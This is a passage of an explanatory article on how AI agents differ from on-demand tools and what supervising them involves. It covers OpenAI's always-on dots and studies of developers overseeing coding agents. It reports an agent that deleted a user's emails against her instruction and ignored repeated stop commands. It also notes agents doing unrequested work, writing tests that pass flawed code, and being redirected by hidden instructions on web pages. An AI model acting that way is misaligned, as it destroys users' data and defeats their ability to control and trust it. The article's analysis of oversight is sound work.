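# How AI agents differ from tools, and how supervising them changes work

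## What separates an agent from a tool

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its actions might include searching files, running code or sending an email. An on-demand tool is software that acts only when a person invokes it and stops once it has returned its result. A calculator is one. Agents are recent as mass products: according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), AI models were broadly available only as chatbots until a couple of years ago. (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models.)

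An agent changes the job of the person who uses it. Someone using a calculator hands over only the sums, while someone using an agent hands over the work itself. The user's job is then to instruct the agent and oversee it, which means watching, checking, correcting or stopping what it does. The time and attention this takes is the oversight burden.

Developers also use "tool" for each function that an agent can call, such as a web search or a calendar, and they call a single action by an agent a "tool call". This sense of "tool" is unrelated to the contrast between agents and on-demand tools.

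### The payroll program and the thermostat

Programmers were arguing about this contrast long before LLMs. By the mid-1990s they had begun to call all sorts of software "agents", and Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions then in use and found no general agreement. Some definitions excluded almost nothing, including one from a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which counted as an agent anything that one could regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

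Franklin and Graesser's own definition is narrower. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. They allowed a software agent's agenda to come from goals that a designer had built in. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment. A robot with only visual sensors, for example, is not an agent in a room without light.

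They tested this on a payroll program. One could say that the program senses the world through its input and acts on the world through its output, so it passes the textbook's test. It fails their test, first because its output does not normally change what it senses later. This month's pay slips, for example, don't affect the hours staff report next month. It also fails to act over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again".

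Those two failures are independent. While discussing a definition from IBM, Franklin and Graesser asked what to make of a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month". They didn't answer the question, but most of the answer follows from their definition. Such a program no longer waits for a person to start it, but its output still has no effect on its next input, so it isn't an agent.

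The task doesn't determine whether a program is an agent either, since two spell checkers that use the same dictionary could differ. An ordinary spell checker, which a writer runs over a document, is not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that corrected mistakes as the writer typed "might well be an agent", because each correction changes the text that the program reads next and the program keeps running for as long as the writer keeps typing.

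A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next, and it may do this for years. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, and a bacterium meets their definition too. They put the thermostat at the bottom of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure", and they conceded that a class this broad was probably too large to be useful without further requirements. When a company advertises software that works around the clock, that alone doesn't show that the software can handle a customer's complaint, because a thermostat also works around the clock and can't.

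### Four things people mean by "continuous"

Franklin and Graesser treated "temporally continuous" as a single property, meaning that a process runs continuously, but this is too coarse for current systems. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code may start on a developer's command and work for an hour, editing a program, running the tests, reading the failures and editing again. During that hour it easily meets their criterion. It then stops until the next command, as the payroll program does. Whether this counts as continuous operation depends on which of four properties is meant: long runs, memory between runs, starting without a request, or standing permission.

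A run is the work an agent does between starting and its next stop, without human input. During a long run, the person doesn't need to be on hand, but there is more to check at the end, and an early mistake can affect more of the work before anyone sees it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, lists compounding errors among the drawbacks of autonomy and mentions the common precaution of capping how many times an agent may repeat its loop.

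Memory between runs doesn't determine whether a system is an agent. An agent could work for six hours and retain nothing the next day, while a chatbot that answers in three seconds could keep a note of the user's allergies for a year. Memory saves people from repeating their instructions, but one mistaken note can affect every later run, and the person checking the result may not know the note exists.

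A system that starts without a request needs a trigger, which is an event or a scheduled time that starts a run. Scheduled triggers are decades old, as the self-calling payroll program suggests. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents*, published in 2025, described agents that "run when prompted or scheduled" and raised the possibility that they would later start themselves in response to goals, context or new events. People who type a request know that work is under way and roughly what should come back, but when an agent reacts to an incoming email, they may first learn of the run from its consequences.

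Standing permission is authority that a person gives in advance for a class of actions. In Anthropic's apps, users can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user might let Claude read a calendar at any time but insist on approving each invitation before it goes out. The request for approval is called an approval prompt. A person or an organisation grants standing permission and can take it back, so it is not a feature of the model.

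Software can have any of these properties without the rest. An always-on agent keeps its memory between runs and can start a run without a new request. One example is OpenAI's dots, which *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes as monitoring a user's work in the background. The table compares always-on agents with four more familiar kinds of software, as people typically use them.

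| System | Long runs | Memory between runs | Starts without a request | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | No | No; the file stores only what the user put there | No | No |
| Chatbot | No; it stops after each reply | In some products | No | Little, perhaps for web searches |
| Scheduled script | Sometimes | Seldom more than a log | Yes, at a set time | Yes, for the commands in the script |
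| Coding agent | Yes, minutes to hours | Sometimes, as notes in the project's files | Seldom; a developer usually starts it | Varies with the developer's settings |
| Always-on agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits that the user or employer sets |

The columns record where an arrangement removes an occasion for a person to look at the work. They don't rank systems by ability, so the scheduled script does better than the coding agent in two columns even though it contains no AI, and a thermostat would do well too.

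AI changes what a permission covers. A script can issue only the commands its author wrote, so anyone can read it to find out what it may do overnight. An AI model chooses its actions during the run, so a standing permission to edit files in a certain folder also covers edits that nobody has listed or imagined. This is why acting on a standing permission, which caused little trouble in payroll software, deserves more attention in an agent.

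### What OpenAI and Anthropic call an agent

Neither company requires an agent to run continuously. OpenAI's developer page *Agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The press pack for OpenAI's 2025 developer conference similarly described "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who collects definitions of "agent", complained that OpenAI was making the term's meaning less clear. His own definition is "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

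Willison has a point, and Franklin and Graesser made a similar one almost thirty years ago. IBM's definition included the phrase "some degree of independence", and they asked whether one would stretch that to include a payroll program. One could stretch the press pack's sentence just as far. OpenAI's longer texts avoid the problem by adding that an LLM makes the decisions. The business guide illustrates the difference with a customer account that has had three failed logins. Under a fixed workflow, the software checks whether the account has been active in the past 24 hours and, if not, locks it and sends a reset email. In a workflow with one LLM step, the model judges the risk from recent location data, and the software then returns to fixed rules. An agent receives only the goal of protecting the account. It analyses the data, picks its tools, revises its plan, asks for clarification if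 necessary and documents what it did.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which LLMs follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the LLM directs its own process. Some customers reserved the word "agent" for fully autonomous systems that operate over extended periods, but Anthropic did not adopt that requirement. In its 2026 account, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, Claude reads photos of receipts from a business trip, enters the amounts and submits the claim, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it might ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

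This loop is close to Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. Current definitions still require this feedback but no longer require a continuously running process. They also exclude the thermostat, because it follows a single rule and has nothing to plan.

The remaining disagreements can affect counts of agents. For a February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic needed a definition it could apply to usage data, so it included any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. OpenAI's guide excludes question-and-answer chatbots, even those that make tool calls, on the grounds that they can't plan or adapt. A chatbot that looks up the travel policy in a personnel system could therefore be an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under OpenAI's. Comparing figures on how many agents are at work requires checking which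 definition each one uses.

Agents may be better defined by degree than by a yes-or-no test. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted*, Bent (2025) quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng on the grey zone between prompting a model once and running an autonomous agent that plans and works through many steps. Bent proposed measuring degrees of "agenticness" along five dimensions, and in September 2026 Lassiter and Bent sorted existing tests and metrics under them in *Defining AI Agents*. Environmental interaction is how well a system understands and affects its surroundings. Learning and adaptation covers how it improves and changes its behaviour. Autonomy is the ability to work without outside guidance, and goal-directed behaviour is the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. Temporal coherence is consistency of memory, context and intent.

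Temporal coherence is distinct from continuous operation, since a ten-minute run can be coherent throughout and a process that runs all year can repeatedly lose track of its task. Temporal coherence does overlap with memory between runs. Long runs and self-starting fit best under autonomy. Standing permission has no dimension of its own, and Lassiter and Bent's survey covers it only through scales that describe what the person does.

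One of those scales, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a useful guide to the forms oversight can take. At the lowest level, the system recommends and a human decides whether to act. With a "human in the loop", the system proposes an action and proceeds only if a human approves. With a "human on the loop", it acts unless someone steps in to stop it. "Out of the loop" means that it acts with no human involvement. Moving from "in" to "on" the loop is a bigger change than the wording suggests, because an inattentive person no longer holds up the work but lets everything through.

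Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they were supposed to take over.

### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so how much oversight to keep would remain a choice even as models improve. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and they distinguish five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their running example, the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, receives the same request at every level, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

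A user who is an operator plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code. It takes no action that the user hasn't invoked or approved, so at this level it is very close to an on-demand tool. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. In the example, the agent reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. The user can take over any part at any time.

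A user acting as a consultant gives up some of that control. The agent plans and carries out the research, asking the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits a blocker, such as a login screen, or needs sign-off on a consequential action. For example, the agent may ask a consultant what format the final report should take, but with an approver it picks the format itself and asks for confirmation. An observer gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch, but can't offer input.

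On this account, a weak agent that does simple work unattended has more autonomy than a strong agent that must consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues' extreme example, which is close to a thermostat, is an agent that can use only a calculator and constantly processes large volumes of sums in the background without supervision.

Their proposed measurement makes this separation less clear. An evaluator would run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement in stages until its success rate passed a threshold. The involvement it needed would determine its level. But a more capable agent would pass with less help and so receive a higher level, whatever its developers had intended. The procedure measures how much autonomy an agent can sustain at a given standard of work, not how much someone has given it. Both are worth knowing, because people who grant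 less autonomy than the agent can sustain use their attention on checks that find little, while those who grant more let errors through.

Assigning someone a role doesn't guarantee that they will perform it, either. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged approvers will rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An approver who clicks yes without reading is in practice an observer, so an agent's design can't by itself establish how much oversight it gets.

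### Staff to manage or power tools to guard

Companies that sell agents often present them as staff. Microsoft's *AI agents* (2025) describes AI as "evolving from a simple tool to an indispensable colleague". Its *How to be an agent boss* forecast that every employee would soon have a team of agents, and that building, managing and delegating to them would become a key part of every job. Lewis Silkin's *2026 Work Trend Index* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's annual report on work, describes agents taking on more of the execution while people direct the work, make the decisions and take responsibility for the outcomes. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* similarly invites readers to think of a "virtual collaborator" that handles complex projects while they attend to other priorities.

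According to OpenAI's business guide, office employees would move from producing work to briefing agents, assessing their output and guiding revisions. They would need the skills of good managers, such as clear communication, sound judgement and the ability to coach. The guide recommends that people review the steps an agent took as well as its result, and that new employees do this alongside experienced ones. The comparison with managers has merit, because a manager also judges work that somebody else did, usually without having watched it, and is answerable for it afterwards.

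In *Agents are power tools*, Peli de Halleux objects to giving agents personalities and calling them teammates, because the comparison is misleading. GitHub Next, a research group at Microsoft-owned GitHub, published the essay, so both views come from the same corporation. De Halleux compares an agent to a chainsaw, which is fast, powerful and dangerous in careless hands, and says users should learn where it fails and use the right safeguards. An agent inside a workflow with fixed constraints is more like the stationary saw in a mill. A whole process, in which people set goals, review outcomes and decide when to intervene, is like a production line. De Halleux argues that teams that treat agents as people will "optimize for personality and intuition" when they should be working on safety, precision and throughput.

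The essay offers a mental model but no measurements, and the staff view comes largely from companies with agents to sell. The two views have more in common than their language suggests, since both leave people to set the goals and review the results. They differ on what should happen after a mistake, and after a long period without one. A manager explains the error to an employee, expects improvement and delegates more as the employee builds a good record. A mill owner changes the guard or the feed, and keeps the guard on even after a year without an accident. If agents are like staff, the oversight burden for each task should fall as people gain experience of a particular agent. If they are like power tools, it should fall mainly when someone improves the constraints and checks around them, and a good record may lead people to watch less closely than they should.

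## OpenAI's dots and other agents that stay on

OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, so it can keep working after its user shuts their laptop. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promotes them as "built to handle everything". According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user sets a dot's goals, chooses which apps to connect and defines what it may do on its own.

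At launch, dots ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and could reach more than 4,000 apps, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can message or call a dot in ChatGPT, or reach it through the workplace chat apps Slack and Teams, and it keeps the context when they switch. When it has no assigned task, a dot looks through the connected apps for something useful to do, which OpenAI calls proactive research. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

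In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) writes that he read OpenAI's announcement several times without seeing what was new, since the AI products he used could already read his documents and calendar and automate recurring tasks. After a few days with a dot, he began to see a difference. The user starts an ordinary chat and decides when to return to it, whereas a dot stays responsible for its work between conversations.

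### When a dot acts and when it asks

A dot does some things without asking the user. During proactive research, its connections to the user's apps are read-only, so it can't send a message or change a file. In other work, an action that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass a check that OpenAI calls auto-review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. Users can also write Custom Rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. According to Keverenge, users must always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

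In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. The dot chose to bring up dinner without being asked, but the user still decided what to eat and whether to pay.

An approval can cover more than the user has in mind. Since 2 December 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Some websites keep sessions open for weeks, so a single approval can give the dot standing access to an account, though auto-review should still apply to risky actions there.

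A user can open the dot's cloud computer at any time, or stop or redirect a task from a view of its background work, but both depend on the user deciding to look. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

A personal dot works for one person, so colleagues who need the same information can miss it. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's email with a new renewal date, which has to reach everyone who acts on that date, not only the person who received it. Reynar's company sells workflow software for this purpose, but the problem is real. OpenAI has also previewed specialist dots, each with its own identity and credentials for a single job, such as procurement or invoice processing. Employers set these up, and OpenAI's engineers help the first customers define each dot's responsibilities.

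OpenAI has quickly widened access to dots. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company extended dots from its Pro plan to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, and to both plans in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. At launch, enterprise customers had dots only if an administrator enabled them, but from 13 January 2027 dots will be on by default.

### Workspace agents and ChatGPT Work

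OpenAI had already released parts of this design in two other products. One is workspace agents, which it previewed in April 2026. A team builds these agents and shares them within its organisation, and they run in the cloud while the team is away. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*, users can schedule them or place them in Slack to respond to requests. They can therefore start without a new instruction from the people who built them, but those people have chosen the job and the trigger.

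ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026, is mainly for long assignments, which the agent may spend hours on. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* gives the example of someone who starts a task on a phone, checks on it between meetings and picks the work up later at a desk.

A dot can do both kinds of work and can also find tasks nobody has assigned. Someone checking a ChatGPT Work report asks whether the agent did the task well. A dot's owner must also ask whether the task needed doing and whether the dot passed over something more important. That last question is hard to answer from a list of finished work, because the list doesn't include tasks the dot skipped.

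### What early users found

In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes testing a dot for the publication Every in the days before the launch. The dot filtered his email and Slack requests so that he could sort through them without opening his inbox. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting request he hadn't read. But Shipper advised most readers to wait a week or two. He had frequent trouble with permissions and dropped messages, and the dot often failed to connect to ChatGPT's built-in browser. He also lost track of whether the dot was supposed to be working on its own computer, in the browser of his main thread or in a separate thread it had started. Even so, he began turning to the dot before opening a new thread in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

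A dropped message does more harm with an agent that works unprompted than with a chatbot. Someone who has just asked a chatbot a question will notice if no answer comes. The owner of a dot may not be expecting a message, so they can't tell from silence whether the dot found no problems or its warning was lost. An owner who has stopped opening the inbox has also given up the most likely way to find out.

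Voorhees (2026) describes a better experience with permissions in *OpenAI's Dots*. A new dot can use only its own virtual computer, and it asks for access to other tools as tasks require them. Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying, perhaps because each one followed from a task he had just set, so he had the reason for it in mind. A request that arises from background work comes without that context.

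Voorhees complained that the dot's work was hard to keep track of. Each user could have only one dot, with one thread, and search didn't cover that thread. After a full day, he had to scroll back to find what the dot had given him earlier. To fix this, he moved large projects into separate Codex threads and had the dot manage them. This tidied the main thread but put another layer between him and the work.

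Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about agents, set up a dot on her phone, gave it no further input and began to receive observations that "honestly amazed" her, though she gave no examples. None of these users recorded how long they spent checking a dot's work or how many of its suggestions were useless, and people who review technology are probably more patient with bugs than most office workers. Their accounts show that dots can catch things people miss, but not whether dots save more work than it takes to oversee them.

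### One cycle of an always-on agent

Suppose a small design firm has an always-on agent that watches for overdue invoices. The agent has standing permission to send a polite first reminder, but anything sterner needs the bookkeeper's approval. The table compares one cycle of the agent's work with the same job done using an on-demand tool, an ordinary accounting program.

| Step | What the agent does | Where the bookkeeper would have looked with an on-demand tool |
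|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A timer starts a run at 8 a.m. | She opens the program, so she knows the job is under way |
| Reading the current state | It reads the ledger, bank records, recent email and its own notes, and finds an £1,800 invoice 14 days overdue | She reads the list of overdue invoices and may spot an odd entry |
| Deciding | It chooses between waiting, sending a reminder and asking her | She decides which customers to chase |
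| Acting or asking | It sends a first reminder, or drafts a sterner letter and requests approval | She reads every letter before it goes out |
| Writing to memory | It records the reminder and adds that this customer pays late | She remembers the case, or writes a note that she will recognise as hers |
| Waiting | It stops until the next morning or until the customer replies | She decides when to return to the job |

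The bookkeeper had six occasions to look. For a first reminder she now has none, and for a sterner letter she has one.

Suppose the customer has paid but left the invoice number off the transfer, so the £1,800 sits unmatched in the bank records. The agent reads the ledger, finds the invoice unpaid and sends a reminder. It also stores a note that the customer pays late. A fortnight later it reads that note, drafts a firm letter and asks for approval. The bookkeeper sees a well-written letter about an unpaid invoice. The letter doesn't mention the unmatched payment, which she might have recognised at once if she had checked the bank records herself.

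The mistake happened at the second step, but the approval comes at the fourth. Approval prompts of this kind help a reviewer catch bad wording more than bad facts, unless the agent shows the evidence along with the draft. A sample instruction in xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a guide to the rival agent Grok Bot, tells the agent to draft a change to an advertising budget and to request approval only after showing the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact. The invoice agent could similarly attach the ledger entry and any unmatched payments of the same amount. This would make the bookkeeper's check better but slower, since she would have more to read.

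### OpenClaw and the deleted email

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps, was popular months before dots appeared. It stays on through a "heartbeat". Every 30 minutes by default, the software prompts the model to check whether anything needs attention, using a checklist the user can write. If nothing does, the agent waits for the next heartbeat. The timer is as simple as the one in a self-starting payroll program, but in OpenClaw the model decides what to do when the timer goes off.

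OpenClaw's best-known failure, which didn't involve the heartbeat, happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her agent to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Screenshots that Willison reproduced include a command to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list, and a note to keep looping "until we clear everything old". At 6 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

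Yue traced the failure to the size of the inbox. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real one held so much text that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces the older part of its conversation with a summary. Long-running agents do this from time to time because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait in that step but kept the task.

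The agent's success with the small inbox was no evidence of how it would handle a task long enough to trigger compaction. A manager who had watched an employee handle the small inbox correctly would reasonably hand over the large one, but Yue had no sign that the conditions had changed for the agent until the email began to disappear.

Where a restriction is set matters as much as how it is worded. Yue's was a sentence in the conversation, so it worked only as long as the model had it in context and followed it. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not delete it, the same lapse would have produced a failed command and an error message. The read-only connections that OpenAI describes for proactive research limit permissions in this way. They don't cover work that a user has assigned, where a dot may need to send and change things, so auto-review and the user's rules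 have to limit what it does there.

xAI advises Grok Bot's users to write limits into their requests, especially for messages, purchases, deletions and changes to permissions. Yue did exactly that. The advice is still sound, because a clear limit prevents many misunderstandings, and xAI recommends using it together with approvals and other controls. The same reasoning applies to stopping an agent. A message that says "stop" is one more piece of text for the model to act on, while a switch that ends the program works whatever the model does.

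### The arithmetic of unsupervised errors

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be likely to make one if it acts often enough. Suppose each action goes wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, so one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Then n actions all go right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of error per action | 20 actions | 100 actions | 500 actions |
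|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

If the invoice agent takes 20 actions each morning and gets one in a thousand wrong, the chance of at least one error on any given morning is 2%. Over 25 working days, or 500 actions, the chance rises to 39%. To lower that to 5%, the agent would have to make only about one error in 10,000 actions.

A bookkeeper who checked the agent's work every day would find a mistake within a day, before the next run built on it, though her checks wouldn't make mistakes less likely. She would find nothing on about 49 mornings out of 50, and few people read the fiftieth log as carefully as the first. People also grow less careful with approval prompts when almost all of them are harmless.

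Real errors are not independent. The agent that mistook a paid invoice for an unpaid one wrote a note that made the next error more likely. In Yue's inbox, one lost instruction made every later deletion wrong. Errors can also share an outside cause. A web page may contain hidden instructions for any agent that reads it to do something its user never wanted. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI acknowledges that its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on the same agent or on thousands of others.

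This changes how errors are distributed more than it changes their average number. With p at 0.1%, 500 actions produce half an error on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If errors come only in batches of ten, because each bad note or lost instruction spoils ten actions in a row, the chance of any error in 500 actions falls from 39% to about 5%, but each failure leaves ten errors to repair. Such an agent would have a cleaner record for most of the year, which would give its owner more reason to stop checking, and a single failure could then send the wrong letter to ten customers.

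## Software developers who direct coding agents

Software developers have gone further than people in other fields in handing work to agents, so the best evidence on what supervising agents involves comes from software. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure doesn't measure how much planning and checking people did, and a company that makes a coding agent is probably an extreme case.

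Other employers keep agents under tighter control. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technologists in 177 countries. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 59% of them used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 37% did so daily, up from 14%. But 63% rarely or never let an agent complete a task without human intervention, and 60% said their agents couldn't make system changes without approval. An intervention could be anything from a line-by-line review to a glance at a summary, which researchers can distinguish through interviews but not through a survey like this.

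### Four kinds of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, though on separate teams, and most had employers who could afford generous use of AI. The developers also described their own habits, and may have made them sound more careful than they are. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight.

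The work begins with setting limits on the agent before it has a task. One developer keeps a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintains a file of basic instructions in the project's repository, which stores its code and the history of every change. Others accept the default settings. One developer, whose agent came from another team, didn't think their own team had any say in which model it used. Several felt they had little control over the agent, whatever settings they chose.

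Developers then plan the task with the agent. One learned not to skip this step after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a different one in another part. To prevent this, developers agree on a design first, split the work into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves. It is hard to know how much to spell out. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. Given only that description, an agent will write T into the program as a fixed stop, whereas a good programmer would add a setting for the length of the break. People infer such requirements from experience, but an agent may need them in writing, and at some point writing them down takes more effort than the agent saves.

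The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. They relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that was taking unusually long. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. One developer found that an agent redirected mid-run seldom got back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that these developers could do without watching because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. That reason doesn't apply when an agent works for hours.

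The developers talked most about reviewing the agents' code, and they reviewed it more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line, because colleagues at meetings would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. Developers take longer to review an agent's code than their own. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while trying to understand code they hadn't written. When an agent fixes one fault, it may also alter other parts of the program, so the developer has to read it all again.

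### Shortcuts in review

The developers had more code than they could read closely, so they took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but some are much safer than others.

Several developers judged the agent's work by its plan. If the plan looked right, they assumed the agent had followed it and didn't look closely at the steps in between. Others skimmed the work. One looked over the names and inputs of each new function before submitting any code and questioned those that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check that the main parts were in place. Skimming like this can reveal a missing part but is much less likely to reveal a wrong calculation inside a part that is present.

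Many also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it can catch only mistakes that affect the chosen cases. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. This approach relies heavily on the tests, which agents often write too. An agent that has misunderstood the task can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, so that the test passes even though the code is wrong.

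Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, measured a related problem by comparing agents with chatbots on statistical programming for economics. The agents removed almost all "loud" failures, in which a script doesn't run or doesn't return every result, but only about half of the silent failures, in which the script runs but returns a wrong value. Suppose that out of 100 chatbot scripts, 20 fail loudly and 10 silently. An agent might cut the total from 30 failures to 5, but all 5 would look like successes. A script that runs is weaker evidence of correctness than a program that passes good tests, so these proportions may not hold for well-tested software. Agents probably still remove a larger share of loud failures than silent ones there, because they can see an error message and fix its cause, but no message alerts them to a silent failure.

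The riskiest shortcut is trusting the agent in an area the developer doesn't know well. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but may not have known enough to recognise a fault. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and gained confidence when they agreed. Agreement is some help, but both agents can make the same mistake if they misread an ambiguous request.

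### Waiting, and agents that check agents

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched developers at work instead of relying on interviews alone. Each of 19 experienced developers brought a task from a real project, worked on it for about 40 minutes with their usual agent while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The study started from Sheridan's model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. The developers saw this model before drawing their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided up the work.

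Park and colleagues identified seven stages in working with coding agents: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. The developer writes a plan, which also serves as the agent's instructions, and then watches or waits while the agent works. If the developer finds a fault during review, they either teach the agent by sending a correction, which starts more work and another review, or fix the fault by hand. Afterwards the developer may update the assets, which are the instruction files, checks and notes that guide later runs.

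Dhanorkar and colleagues' four kinds of oversight do not include waiting, but developers in the later study insisted that waiting was different from monitoring. One developer used the time to plan the next task and start another agent, while a second developer sometimes watched YouTube.

Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 were about review, 230 about updating assets, 204 about planning, 73 about monitoring and 40 about fixing code by hand. The counts reflect what people discuss, not necessarily how they spend their time, but they fit the interviews, in which developers also said much more about review than about monitoring.

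The forum users planned carefully so that they would have less to correct later. Some listed the files an agent could change and what it must leave alone. One recommended writing a one-line definition of "done" before the agent starts, such as a particular test passing with no changes outside a particular file. Anything beyond that is then outside the task. These limits matter because agents tend to add work that wasn't requested. One developer counted any work outside the plan as a problem, even if it looked reasonable, and another described agents making one fix after another based on their own earlier assumptions.

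Many users also had agents check other agents. One developer ran separate reviews for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice. Another used models from several providers, on the theory that each misses different mistakes. These checks remove the obvious mistakes before a person sees the work, so the person has less to read. But the remaining faults are the ones the agents missed, and they are likely to be harder for a person to spot too.

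Developers who keep repeating an instruction can put it in a reusable form. The simplest is a written note, such as a file listing past mistakes. A stronger one is a hook, which is ordinary code that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. One developer's hook runs the most relevant test right after each edit, so the agent finds out that it has broken something before it makes more edits. Another developer explained that an agent may give written guidance less weight as its context fills up, whereas a hook runs every time. A hook is more like a guard on one of de Halleux's power tools, whereas Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent was only written guidance.

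Some forum users said that careful planning let their agents run for days without interruption. Park and colleagues didn't test such claims, and they list whether more planning reduces later correction as a question for future research.

### What happened to output

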